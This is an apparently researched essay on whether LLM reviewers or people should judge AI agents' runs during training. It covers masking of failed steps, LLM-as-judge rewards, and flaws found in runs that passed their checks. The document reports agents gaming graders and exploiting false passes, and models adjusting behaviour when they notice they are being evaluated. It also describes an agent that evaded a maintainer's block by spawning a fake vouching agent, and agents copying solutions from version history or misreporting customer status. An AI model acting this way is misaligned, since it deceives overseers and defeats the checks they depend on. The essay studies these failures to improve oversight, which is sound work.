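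Relabelling works best when the agent did something coherent but stopped early or broke a condition of the task, for example by finding a supplier just above the price limit. Runs that failed because a tool crashed leave little to relabel. The method also never shows the agent how to do the task it failed, which may be one reason the gains shrank when Ding repeated the process. A second round added 1.4 percentage points and a third only 0.3.

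Slinko and colleagues at the software company JetBrains keep the original task and remove the bad steps from what the student learns. An LLM reviewer, called a critic, labels each step of a failed run as good, unnecessary or harmful. During training, the harmful steps stay in the student's context, but the student does not learn to reproduce them, a technique called masking. If the agent later recovered from a mistake, the student can learn the recovery. JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, an article for general readers, notes that the critic needs only one call per run, because it reads the whole run and returns a short list of labels.

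Labelling 5,000 failed runs with Claude Sonnet 4 as the critic cost $660. The student was a 32-billion-parameter coding model that repaired 7.0% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified before training.

| Runs used for training | Faults repaired |
|---|---|
| 5,000 failed | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failed, harmful steps masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful | 30.9% |
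| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed, harmful steps masked in the failed runs | 32.2% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed, harmful steps masked in both | 29.4% |

The student learned a great deal even from unmasked failures, because a much stronger model had produced them. Masking added about 1 percentage point to training on failures alone, and this result held up over repeated training. The 1.3-point gain over using only successful runs is less certain, because two students trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average.

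Slinko and colleagues labelled 444 steps themselves and found that the critic caught only 28% of the harmful ones. About 60% of the steps it flagged were harmful. The critic was Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, and a current model would probably do better. Even a weak critic can be useful here, because a missed mistake leaves the training data no worse than it would have been without a critic. False alarms can do more harm. When the researchers also masked flagged steps in successful runs, performance was worse than with training on successful runs alone. JetBrains Research advises tuning the critic's strictness for each dataset.

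Some of this filtering doesn't need a language model. *SWE-Lego* (2026) describes a text rule that searches for error messages in the software's output and masks the steps that caused them. The rule improved performance by more than 2 percentage points. Such a rule catches an invalid command but not a valid edit to the wrong file.

### The LLM reviewer as the reward

All four of these pipelines still use an outcome checker to determine which runs succeeded. Developers usually have no such checker for a phone or a live website, because they don't control the software and many end states may be acceptable. They can use an LLM reviewer's verdict as the reward instead.

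When the agent finishes, software sends the reviewer the task, the list of actions and one or more screenshots. The reviewer answers yes or no, which software converts to a reward of 1 or 0. Training then proceeds as it would with an outcome checker. In GRPO, for example, the reward goes into the advantage formula given earlier. The prompt in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) contains little more than the user's request, the action history, the final screen and an instruction to reply YES or NO. Yang and colleagues also give the reviewer recent screenshots and the browser's feedback on each action. Their agent earns a positive reward only if it also follows the required format, and repeated format errors earn a negative one.

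DigiRL, an early example, trained an agent to carry out requests on Android phones, such as searching a shop's website for a product and selecting the first result. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the runs after seeing a few examples that people had labelled, and its verdicts differed from human ones in 2.8% of cases on average. An agent that imitated human demonstrations succeeded 17.7% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the DigiRL agent. An earlier method, which imitated runs that an automatic evaluator had judged successful, reached 57.8%. Much of the improvement therefore came from practice with automatic verdicts, and less from DigiRL's more elaborate training algorithm.

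WebRL, another early system, trained a dedicated judge and worked on self-hosted copies of websites. Yang and colleagues compared training pipelines, and all the systems that trained on the open web used language models as judges. Those with rule-based rewards trained in simulations, on self-hosted sites or on fixed datasets. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to imitate GPT-4.1 and found that it worked as well, which removes most of the $545 cost. Their 4-billion-parameter agent completed 67.0% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a test on live websites. It outperformed MolmoWeb, an agent twice its size that had learned from 278,000 curated runs.

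Darwin Mobile Agent, a system from Huawei and University College London, also trains agents to use phones. Before training, Beechey and colleagues tested their reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 296 runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. They tried nine versions of its input. Given only the final state, the reviewer matched the human labels on 76% of the English runs and 80% of the Chinese ones. Given every screenshot and action, it matched them on 85% and 87%. Marking on the screenshots where the agent had tapped raised agreement to 90% and 89%. Also asking the reviewer to infer the purpose of each action did not help.

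The check shows that a developer can improve a reviewer considerably by changing what it sees. The final figures are probably a little high, because the researchers used the same 296 runs to choose the best version and to measure it. About 7% of the English runs that the reviewer accepted were false passes, and an agent might learn to produce more of them. In the later experiment, success rose steadily on eight simple tasks, such as setting an alarm for 9 a.m. on weekdays. That experiment tested the training system, so it provides little evidence of how the reviewer would handle harder tasks.

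### The reliance on known answers and stronger models

These pipelines still depend on human work. People wrote the prompts and most of the tasks, and several pipelines also need known answers or human labels.

| Pipeline | What decides whether a run succeeded | Reviewing model | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The benchmark's checks | GPT-4o | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Software tests; developers' patches also guide the hints | DeepSeek-V3 | None |
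| Ding | The benchmark's checks | GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B | 200 sampled new tasks per benchmark |
| Slinko and colleagues | Software tests | Claude Sonnet 4 | 444 steps |
| Bai and colleagues | The reviewer | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Example runs and an accuracy check |
| Beechey and colleagues | The reviewer | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 296 runs |

The main objection is that a model can replace the human reviewer only because it has an advantage over the agent. If the advantage is a known answer, someone had to produce that answer, and the method won't work on tasks that lack one. If the advantage is greater ability, the agent may only be acquiring abilities that a stronger model already has. In that case the method can help small models catch up, but it can't help a developer train the strongest model available.

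Supporters can reply that known answers are often a by-product of ordinary work. Software developers have published huge numbers of fixes for their own reasons, and Hindsight Hint Distillation turns those fixes into hints without further human work. This argument is strong for programming but weaker for tasks such as planning a trip, where nobody has recorded a correct result.

There is also evidence that the reviewer need not be the stronger model. DeepSeek-V3 scored lower on SWE-bench Verified than the agents it wrote hints for, but it could still help them because it was given the answer. This fits Zeng and colleagues' finding that critiques became less useful without such information. In Ding's experiment, GPT-4o improved from 22.3% to 29.9% on WebArena even though the smaller GPT-4o-mini wrote the new tasks. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) reports that small critics, trained to guide coding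 agents while they worked, raised the success rates of six larger agents by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. Without a critic, those agents repaired at most 22% of the faults, so stronger agents might gain less.

A weaker model can be a useful reviewer if judging an action is easier than choosing one. Li and Zhong (2025) found some support for this in *How well can LLMs provide planning feedback in grounded environments?* In a crafting game, DeepSeek-R1 picked the better of two moves 89% of the time but named the best move only 78% of the time, although guessing would get half of the two-way choices right. Judging was harder with a simulated robot arm, where the same model picked the better of two movements only 56% of the time.

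The objection is hardest to answer when the agent is already among the strongest models and the task has no known answer. Beechey and colleagues accept that an outside reviewer limits how far an agent can improve, and they think checking an open-ended task can be about as hard as doing it. They propose that the agent should eventually learn to verify its own work, so that its judgement improves along with its other abilities, but they have not yet tested this.

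## The case for keeping people as the standard of judgement

Some researchers welcome LLM reviewers as assistants but would not let them define what counts as good. On this view, a model may read runs, sort them and propose verdicts, but if someone who has read a run carefully disagrees, that person's verdict stands, because the agent exists to serve people.

### Circularity

To measure how often an LLM reviewer is right, a developer must compare its verdicts with verdicts from another source. If that source is a second language model, the developer then needs to know how often that model is right, so people eventually have to label some runs. Beechey and colleagues could measure their reviewer's false passes only because people had labelled 296 runs.

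Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) point out in *Who Validates the Validators?* that an LLM reviewer can be fully aligned with a person only if that person labels every output, in which case the reviewer saves no work. Any smaller check leaves some doubt about the outputs that no person read.

A high agreement score doesn't remove that doubt. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes a common practice in which experts rate a sample and the developer calculates how well the model agrees with them. If agreement is high enough, the developer discards the human ratings and uses the model instead. But a model can agree with people while judging something else. For example, a reviewer that approves every calendar run ending with the message "Event created" will agree with people as long as the agent gets the times right, but it will keep approving runs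 when the agent starts getting them wrong. Agreement can also vary widely within one job. In a study of empathic communication that Kim cites, agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

The circularity argument is sound, but it only shows that some human labels must remain. People might not have to judge many runs. For tasks with known answers, an outcome checker can supply most of the comparison, although people still have to write the checks. Labels also go out of date, because training changes what an agent does. The 296 runs show only how the reviewer handled the agents that produced them, so a developer who relies on a reviewer throughout training needs new labels from time to time.

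### Criteria drift

People often don't know exactly what they want until they have read some outputs. Shankar and colleagues watched nine professionals who build products with language models try to write automatic checks for a small task. For this task, GPT-3.5 had picked up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets and described each one in a sentence. The participants used a tool called EvalGen, which has GPT-4 suggest criteria and then generates several candidate checks for each one, either as code or as prompts for an LLM reviewer. While they waited, they marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen kept the checks that best matched their marks.

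Marking the outputs changed the participants' criteria. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two began by rejecting any answer with an entity that was not a proper noun, but after reading more answers they wanted to accept those in which most entities were proper nouns. Another participant had a rule about hashtags and then had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

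If the same happens with agents, someone who writes a reviewer prompt before reading the runs may set a standard they would later reject. For example, they might not think to mention other events in a prompt for calendar tasks until they see an agent delete Bob's lunch to make room for a meeting.

The study was small, and each participant had at most 40 minutes with the tool. Most worked on a task the researchers had chosen, so their criteria may have been less settled than those of a developer who knows the product. Criteria should also drift less when success has an exact definition, as when an agent must change one score in a spreadsheet. Eight of the nine participants said that GPT-4's suggestions reflected what they wanted, so the study doesn't show that people must draft the criteria themselves. The participants mainly decided which criteria to keep and what those criteria meant.

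### The grader sets the goal

When an LLM reviewer supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent learns to produce whatever the reviewer accepts, including its false passes.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on human ratings, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 alongside Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports their argument that training rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano told the audience that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him saying that models can notice when someone is testing them, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator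 is looking for.

The warning also applies to human graders. The method Christiano helped invent uses human ratings, and Hinton complained that a system can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent tried to deceive a person directly. In a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user of the product and vouched for the request.

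Human verdicts are most useful as a standard when developers keep them out of the reward. Suppose the share of runs that an LLM reviewer passes rises from 60% to 90% during training, while people who read a sample find that the true success rate is still 60%. The gap shows that the agent is learning to satisfy the reviewer without getting better at the task. If the human verdicts were also part of the reward, the agent might learn to satisfy those people too, and the gap could disappear.

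Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

### A parallel dispute over search engines

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search, have had a similar argument since 2023 and have tested both sides of it. They compare search systems using a collection of documents, a set of topics and a list of the documents relevant to each topic. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1991, people judge which documents are relevant. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, says this typically takes six contractors two to four weeks. *Perspectives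 on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) set out a range of ways for people and models to share the work.

The best-known case for replacing the contractors comes from Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*. At TREC 2024, 19 teams submitted 77 sets of search results for 301 topics. GPT-4o graded passages for every topic from 0 (nothing to do with the query) to 3 (perfectly relevant), and NIST's assessors independently graded passages for 27 of the topics. The researchers ranked the submissions by each set of grades and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

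τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Tau was between 0.89 and 0.94, depending on the measure of search quality. At 0.89, the two rankings agree on about 19 of every 20 pairs of systems. For individual topics, tau averaged only 0.55 on one common measure, but many of the disagreements cancelled out across topics. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that agreement on the overall ranking is enough, because the judgements are meant to compare systems. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) notes that human assessors also often disagree about relevance, yet the ranking of systems stays fairly stable. The rankings did not obviously improve when people judged only the passages that the model had not rejected, or when they corrected its grades.

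Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reply that weak systems inflate the agreement because they are easy to tell apart from good ones. Among the top 20 systems, tau fell to 0.51, which means the two rankings ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. A researcher who wants to show an improvement on the best existing system needs judgements that are reliable among these top systems.

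One team deliberately built its submission around an LLM's relevance judgements, and it ranked 5th by GPT-4o's grades but 28th by human grades. Clarke and Dietz also simulated a contest in which every system used GPT-4o's grades to reorder its results. Tau, which measures agreement between the model's ranking of systems and the human one, dropped from about 0.85 to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and was −0.40 among the top five. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by the model's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 by the human ones.

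This simulation is the closest parallel to training an agent on an LLM reviewer's verdicts. Reordering the results with the model's grades also improved the systems by human standards, so the grades were useful, but the scores based on them greatly exaggerated the improvement. The case was extreme because the same grades were used to reorder the results and to score them. The result for the top five is also weak evidence, since five systems make only ten pairs and people had judged only 27 topics.

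Soboroff objects that an answer key limits what an evaluation can measure. If a new system finds a relevant document that the key omits, the evaluation counts it as an error, so no system can score better than the key. He accepts that human keys have the same limit, but thinks human performance is the right ideal for a tool meant to extend what people can do. He makes an exception for a model with privileged information, such as human judgements on the same topics. The two sides of the dispute overlap, since Soboroff also co-authored Upadhyay and colleagues' study.

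The ceiling matters less for agent tasks where checking is easier than doing. Soboroff treats retrieval and evaluation as the same problem, because both require predicting which documents are relevant. But checking a software repair can be easier than making one, so a reviewer may recognise success in an agent more capable than itself. The ceiling is still a concern for open-ended tasks, where checking may not be easier.

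Reliable averages are also less useful for training than for comparing search engines. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, so the lower agreement on individual topics matters more. Random errors may still average out over many tasks, but a mistake that the reviewer makes consistently can shape what the agent learns.

More recent papers have not settled the dispute. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) also describes high agreement on overall rankings and lower agreement on individual topics. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) calls heavy reliance on automated judgements risky and aims to keep people for cases where the model has low confidence. According to *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026), many studies warn about circularity but few have tested it.

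### Comments from people, criteria from a model

*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which people say what they like or dislike about a run and language models turn their comments into criteria.

1. A person reads a run and comments freely, for example that the agent did not choose the iPhone 14 or 15.
2. GPT-4o splits the comment into separate points. It links each to something the agent did and marks it as praise or criticism.
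3. Another model, o3-mini, groups similar points from many runs into criteria, each with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour.
4. An LLM reviewer rates runs as good, bad or not applicable on each criterion.
5. GPT-4o checks how well the ratings match the human comments.

The last step calculates coverage, the share of human points that match a rating, and redundancy, the share of ratings that match no human point. In one example, an agent had to find a recipe with chicken and quinoa. The person praised the agent's efficiency but complained that the recipe lacked those ingredients. The reviewer gave four ratings. One matched the complaint and none matched the praise, so coverage was 50% and redundancy was 75%. Software tries sets of different sizes and chooses one with close to the highest coverage and as little redundancy as possible.

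The best coverage ranged from 60% for conversations between agents playing social roles to 88% for web tasks. It fell by less than 5% on comments that the models had not used to write the criteria. People checked samples of the models' work and fully agreed with 95% of the links between comments and behaviour, 92% of the reviewer's ratings and 90% of the final matches. They did not check the grouping directly because it involved more than 400 points. This gap is important because the grouping determines the criteria.

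Zhu and colleagues also used the method to improve an agent that played a puzzle game. Before each of three stages, people commented on 18 runs covering six of the game's 40 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the agent's prompt to raise its scores on criteria derived from the comments. The success rate across all 40 tasks rose by 20%, although the procedure did not optimise directly for success. Repeated rewriting might have produced some of that gain without the comments. Commenting took less than five minutes a run, or under four and a half hours in total.

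The first two stages each produced five criteria and the third produced one more. This fits the idea of criteria drift, since new behaviour gave people new things to comment on. But the method can only cover what people mention. Annotators of web runs saw text without screenshots, and none of the criteria captured errors in reading the page visually, which caused 25% of failures according to an earlier analysis. The redundancy figure also penalises a correct rating if the person overlooked the behaviour.

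### Noise, fatigue and scale

Supporters of automation can point out that human labels are also unreliable. For the query "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", a NIST assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. GPT-4o rejected it, and Upadhyay and colleagues agreed with the model. Their study had only one human assessor per topic, so it can't show whether the model disagreed with people more than people disagree with each other.

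*The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports that language models are often more self-consistent than human annotators. Consistency helps when the verdicts are right, but if a model makes the same error every time, an agent in training can learn to exploit it. Some disagreement between people also reflects real differences of opinion, which a single model's verdicts would hide.

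Tired or distracted readers make mistakes too. In Shankar and colleagues' study, one participant twice marked an output as bad to be consistent with earlier marks. Several participants did not trust their own grades on criteria such as word count, which a short program can check perfectly. This is a good reason to give mechanical checks to software. Soboroff suggests having a language model follow the human assessor and watch for mistakes, which would leave the final decision with the person.

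The objection from scale is harder to answer. One person reading for a full week could cover only about 1% of the runs that Yang and colleagues' LLM reviewer judged in a typical training run, and would probably miss a fault that appeared in one run in a thousand. People can therefore remain the standard in reinforcement learning only by setting the criteria and judging a sample, while a model gives nearly all the verdicts. Even Upadhyay and colleagues' case for automation depended on such a sample. Their evidence for trusting the model on 274 topics was the 27 other topics that people had judged.

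## Are the failed runs the ones that need reading?

To save human effort, Alakuijala and colleagues read only runs that the outcome checker had failed. This is a good way to find mistakes to correct, but it is riskier when the agent also learns from runs that passed, because some of those contain serious mistakes that nobody has looked for.

### Why reading failures pays

A failed run almost certainly contains a mistake, so reading one rarely wastes time. After the first round of training, the agents in *Memento No More* often failed to print values for inspection, gave tools the wrong arguments and misread documents they had retrieved. Because such mistakes recur and each hint is reusable, Alakuijala and colleagues needed to read only some of the failures.

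The idea of saving help for mistakes is older than language-model agents. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, had a trained game-playing program, the teacher, advise a student program that was still learning by RL. The teacher could suggest an action only a fixed number of times, and the researchers compared four ways of using up this budget:

- **Early advising:** the teacher advises in the first situations the student meets.
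- **Importance advising:** the teacher waits for situations in which the choice of action matters.
- **Mistake correcting:** the student announces what it is about to do, and the teacher advises only if the situation is important and the action is wrong.
- **Predictive advising:** the teacher does the same but has to guess what the student is about to do.

They defined the importance of a situation s as

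I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the teacher's estimate of the total reward that will follow from action a. In Pac-Man, the importance is low when every direction is about equally good and high when one of them leads into a ghost.

The Pac-Man teacher could give advice 1,000 times over the student's 1,000 training games, and a single well-played game takes about 2,000 steps. Mistake correcting consistently worked better than importance advising. The differences were smaller in Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill.

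Mistake correcting uses less advice, but the teacher still has to check every action the student announces. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016) argued that a human teacher could not realistically watch all the time. In their Pac-Man experiment, students whose teacher corrected important mistakes scored an average of 3,056 points after 200 training games, compared with 2,688 for the next-best strategy. But the teacher had to watch about 90 games before its advice ran out. When the student chose when to ask for attention, the teacher watched less and the student learned about as well.

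An outcome checker can also be used to decide which runs to read, but it has less information than Torrey and Taylor's teacher, which had a preferred move for every situation and compared each action with it. The checker examines only the result, so it doesn't flag runs where an agent does something wrong but still reaches the correct result.

### Rule-breaking in runs that passed

Two studies from 2026 looked for this in customer-service agents. Both used versions of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent must follow a company's written policy while helping a simulated customer. Its checkers mainly test whether the company's database ends up in the right state.

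*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three agents on airline and retail tasks. An LLM reviewer, GPT-5, read each run along with the policy and the expected outcome. It looked for actions that broke the policy, false statements about the policy or the customer's data, and claims that did not match what the agent had done. It also checked whether the agent had respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. The reviewer found at least one fault in about 27% of the successful runs by the GPT-5 agent and in more than three-quarters of those by Mistral-Large-3.

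The researchers then read all 131 successful airline runs that the reviewer had flagged. They confirmed violations in 30 of the GPT-5 agent's 32 flagged runs. In the other two, the reviewer had blamed the agent for something the simulator did.

In one confirmed case, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delayed flight. The agent looked up her record, which listed her as a regular member, but transferred her to a human colleague with a note describing her as Gold. The run passed because the checker required only that the agent look up her record and leave the database unchanged. A colleague who trusted the note could have given her compensation she was not entitled to. In another passing run, the Kimi-K2-Thinking agent told a customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m.

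Some of the confirmed cases also show problems with the benchmark. One GPT-5 run passed only because the simulator ended the conversation before the agent could make a new booking the customer had asked for. The airline's policy allowed the booking, but the checker would have failed the run for changing the database. The run still counted as a violation, partly because the agent had earlier tried to transfer the customer against her explicit wishes.

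*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a language model to check runs against them. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with full reward, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule.

Many of the violations were formal, so that figure is less serious than it sounds. The most common, with 449 of 723 violations, was sending the customer a message and calling a tool at the same time, which usually makes no difference to the customer. In another 11, the agent did arithmetic itself when the rules required a calculator. One of its sums, $248 + $259 = $507, was correct, although skipping the calculator makes an unnoticed error more likely.

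Other violations were more worrying. In 30 instances, Claude made a change without checking that it had worked. The most serious violations were by another agent, o4-mini, which in 7 instances altered customers' accounts without verifying their identity. These counts include each agent's failed runs, so we can't tell from them how many of the 48 successful runs that broke rules contained a serious violation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also a 2024 model, and newer agents may follow instructions better.

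### Code that passes its tests

Work that people would reject can also pass software tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of open-source projects whether they would accept code written by AI agents. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the contributions that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. This estimate allows for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

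The Decoder reports that many of the rejections were for functional errors, not style. These were false passes, because the code passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Unlike human developers, they had no chance to revise their work after criticism, so METR does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

*AgentLens* (2026) found that 10.7% of passing runs on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks were "Lucky Passes", which reached a correct outcome through a weak process. Its software compared runs with a reference built from successful runs on the same task, to check whether the agent had worked coherently and without much waste. The rate of Lucky Passes ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models.

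| Study | Passing runs examined | What counted as a flaw | Share with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentLens* | Coding, eight models | A weak process behind a correct result | 10.7% |
| Cao and colleagues | Customer service, GPT-5 | A broken policy, false statement or ignored request | About 27% |
| METR | Coding, agents from 2024 and 2025 | Maintainers would not accept the code | Roughly half |
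| Sharma and colleagues | Customer service, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Any broken rule, including formal ones | 83% |

The studies used different agents and tasks, but much of the variation in their results probably comes from how they defined a flaw. A developer therefore has to decide which flaws matter before estimating how common they are.

Checkers also fail some correct runs. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, tests written for one particular code change can be too strict when an agent solves the problem another way. People who read only failed runs will find these false fails and can repair the checker, but they will miss its false passes.

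### What training does with a flawed success

The harm from an unread flaw depends on how developers train the agent. If they train it only on corrected steps, a flawed but successful run that nobody reads supplies no correction. The agent keeps its bad habit, but training does not reinforce it.

When developers train an agent to imitate flawed runs that passed, or reward it for them, they teach it the flaw. Coding agents are commonly trained to imitate successful runs, and *TrajectoryDB* (2026) lists SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and R2E-Gym as projects that have done this. Reinforcement learning has the same problem. In GRPO, the run with the false Gold membership would earn the same reward as a legitimate success, so training would reinforce the false note too. *Memento No More* partly shares the problem because it trains on complete runs as well as corrected steps.

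One remedy is to review the successes before training on them. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *ROSS*, did this with runs saved from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. The agent had practised on about 4,000 software tasks. Their procedure for these runs had four stages:

1. The outcome checker discards every failed run.
2. An LLM reviewer goes through each passing run step by step and looks for false claims and faulty actions. A sensible test that finds nothing does not count as an error, and a later success does not excuse an earlier mistake.
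3. A second call to a language model finds the smallest piece of text that contains each error.
4. The agent trains on the run with those pieces masked, as in the method of Slinko and colleagues.

| Training | Faults repaired in SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| After reinforcement learning | 64.2% |
| Then imitating complete passing runs | 65.2% |
| Then imitating passing runs with errors masked | 68.4% |

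The procedure also drops runs whose errors it cannot locate reliably, so masking may not explain the whole difference. A separate experiment on mathematics, coding and instruction-following questions isolated the effect of masking. Training on complete passing answers lowered the average score from 58.4% to 57.7%. Removing answers that the reviewer rejected raised it to 58.5%, and masking the unwanted parts of the remaining answers raised it to 62.2%.

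The model's answers still needed masking as it improved. In coding answers that passed, the masked share of the text rose from 23% early in training to 28% later. Most of the masked passages in coding were redundant exploration, so these percentages don't measure how common serious errors were.

These results seem to conflict with those of Slinko and colleagues, who found that masking flagged steps in successful runs made their agent worse. Their reviewer read a whole run in one call, and only about 60% of the steps it flagged were harmful. Zhang and colleagues used a more elaborate review and masked smaller pieces of text, which probably removed less good material. They also trained the agent on its own past runs, whereas Slinko and colleagues used runs from a stronger model. Reviewing successful runs can therefore improve training, but many false alarms can cancel the benefit.

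### The error rate that nobody measures

Checking only one kind of result leads to what medical researchers call verification bias. Suppose 1,000 patients take a new test for a disease and 100 test positive. Doctors biopsy those 100 and find the disease in 80. They know the test was wrong about 20 patients, but not how many cases it missed. The test found every case if none of the other 900 patients has the disease, but only half if 80 of them do.

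Reading only failed runs shows how often the checker rejects good work, but not how often it accepts bad work. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and 900 pass. If 10% of the passing runs are flawed, which is close to the rate in *AgentLens*, a reviewer who reads only the 100 failures will miss 90 flawed runs.

Starting with the failures still makes sense. If each run takes five minutes to read and every failure contains a mistake, a person finds one every five minutes. Among the passing runs, they would need about 50 minutes to find each flaw, and reading all 900 would take 75 hours.

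As the agent improves, flawed runs that pass can outnumber failed runs. If 980 of 1,000 runs pass and 10% of those are still flawed, there are 98 flawed successes and only 20 failures. A person who reads only the failures then has less to read, but misses most of the remaining problems, which are in runs that the checker accepted.

A random sample of passing runs can show whether this is happening. If a share p of them is flawed, the chance that n randomly chosen runs contain no flaw is

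(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.03 and n = 100, this is about 0.048. If the true rate were 3% or more, a person who read 100 passing runs would have less than a 5% chance of finding nothing. A clean sample of 100 therefore lets the developer say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%. In general, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs read.

| Passing runs read, none flawed | Reading time at 5 minutes each | Upper limit on the flaw rate |
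|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.5 hours | About 10% |
| 100 | 8.3 hours | About 3% |
| 300 | 25 hours | About 1% |

Even a limit of 3% allows up to 27 flawed runs among the 900. The limit also covers only flaws that the reader would notice, and flaws are harder to notice in a passing run because nothing signals a mistake. Like other human labels, the sample goes out of date as training continues.

### Choosing which passing runs to read

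Reading runs at random is good for estimating a rate but slow for finding flaws, and an LLM reviewer can narrow the search. In Cao and colleagues' study, 30 of the 32 flagged GPT-5 runs had real violations, so reading flagged successes was almost as productive as reading failures. AgentPex costs about 2 cents a run, so checking 900 passing runs would cost about $17. A developer would first have to switch off or group the formal rules, because otherwise AgentPex might flag most of the runs. Sharma and colleagues warn that people who receive too many minor alerts will stop acting on them.

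However, this moves the verification bias to the LLM reviewer. Cao and colleagues read every flagged airline success but did not check the unflagged ones in the same way. Their 94% confirmation rate means that the reviewer raised few false alarms on the GPT-5 runs, but it does not measure how many violations the reviewer missed. People would also need to read a random sample of unflagged runs, and statistical methods can then combine their verdicts with the reviewer's.

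Other methods select runs that show conflicts or unusual behaviour. The labelling procedure in *OpenClawBench* (2026) can send a run to a person when its outcome conflicts with the evidence from its steps, as might happen when a run passes despite an obviously faulty step.

*Hodoscope* (2026) compares groups of runs, such as those of different models, and looks for actions that are much more common in one group. It then suggests an order for people to review them, favouring actions that are typical of that group but unlike those already on the list, so that people don't keep reading the same behaviour. In one experiment, it highlighted a cluster of actions in which a coding agent exploited the project's version history, which can contain the solution. An agent that copies the solution from there may pass every test, so people who read only failed runs would miss it.

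### When there are no known answers

Without an outcome checker, developers must rely on other signs of failure, such as errors in the agent's code and runs that never finish. Run length is another sign. According to *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026), Majgaonkar and colleagues found that coding agents' longer and more variable runs were often failures.

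These signals find agents that crash or get stuck, but they miss an agent that finishes normally with a wrong answer, such as the one that listed the same institution twice. They also flag some good runs, because an agent can hit an error, understand it and recover.

An LLM reviewer that checks rules adds some information about which runs failed. Sharma and colleagues tested how well one of AgentPex's scores could identify failed runs without the answers. In a random pair of one failed and one successful run, the failed run had the worse score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At one possible cut-off, the score flagged 48% of the failures. Some errors were impossible to see in the conversation because they appeared only in the database.

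A poor guess about where the mistakes are can be worse than a simpler rule. In one of Torrey and Taylor's experiments, the teacher predicted the student's next action correctly only 61% of the time, and predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising. With better predictions, it usually did better. Before relying on crashes, length or a reviewer's score to find failures, a developer can label a random sample of runs by hand and check how many failures each signal identifies. The sample must include runs that finished normally, because otherwise silent failures won't be counted.

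### A direct comparison

The evidence shows that flawed successes exist and can be common, but the main question is whether reading them is worth the time it takes away from reading failures. Researchers could test this by giving two teams the same agent, runs and number of hours. One team would read only failures, while the other would spend perhaps a third of its time on randomly chosen successes. Each team would write hints, and the researchers would train a separate copy of the agent on each team's hints.

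People who did not know which copy produced each run would then read a random sample of new runs, including successes, and grade every violation by severity. If the second copy committed fewer serious violations and completed about as many tasks, the effort saved by reading only failures would not be worth the additional violations. If the copies did not differ, developers could leave the passing runs unread. The researchers should repeat the comparison with training that also imitates or rewards passing runs, where an unread flaw is likely to do more damage.

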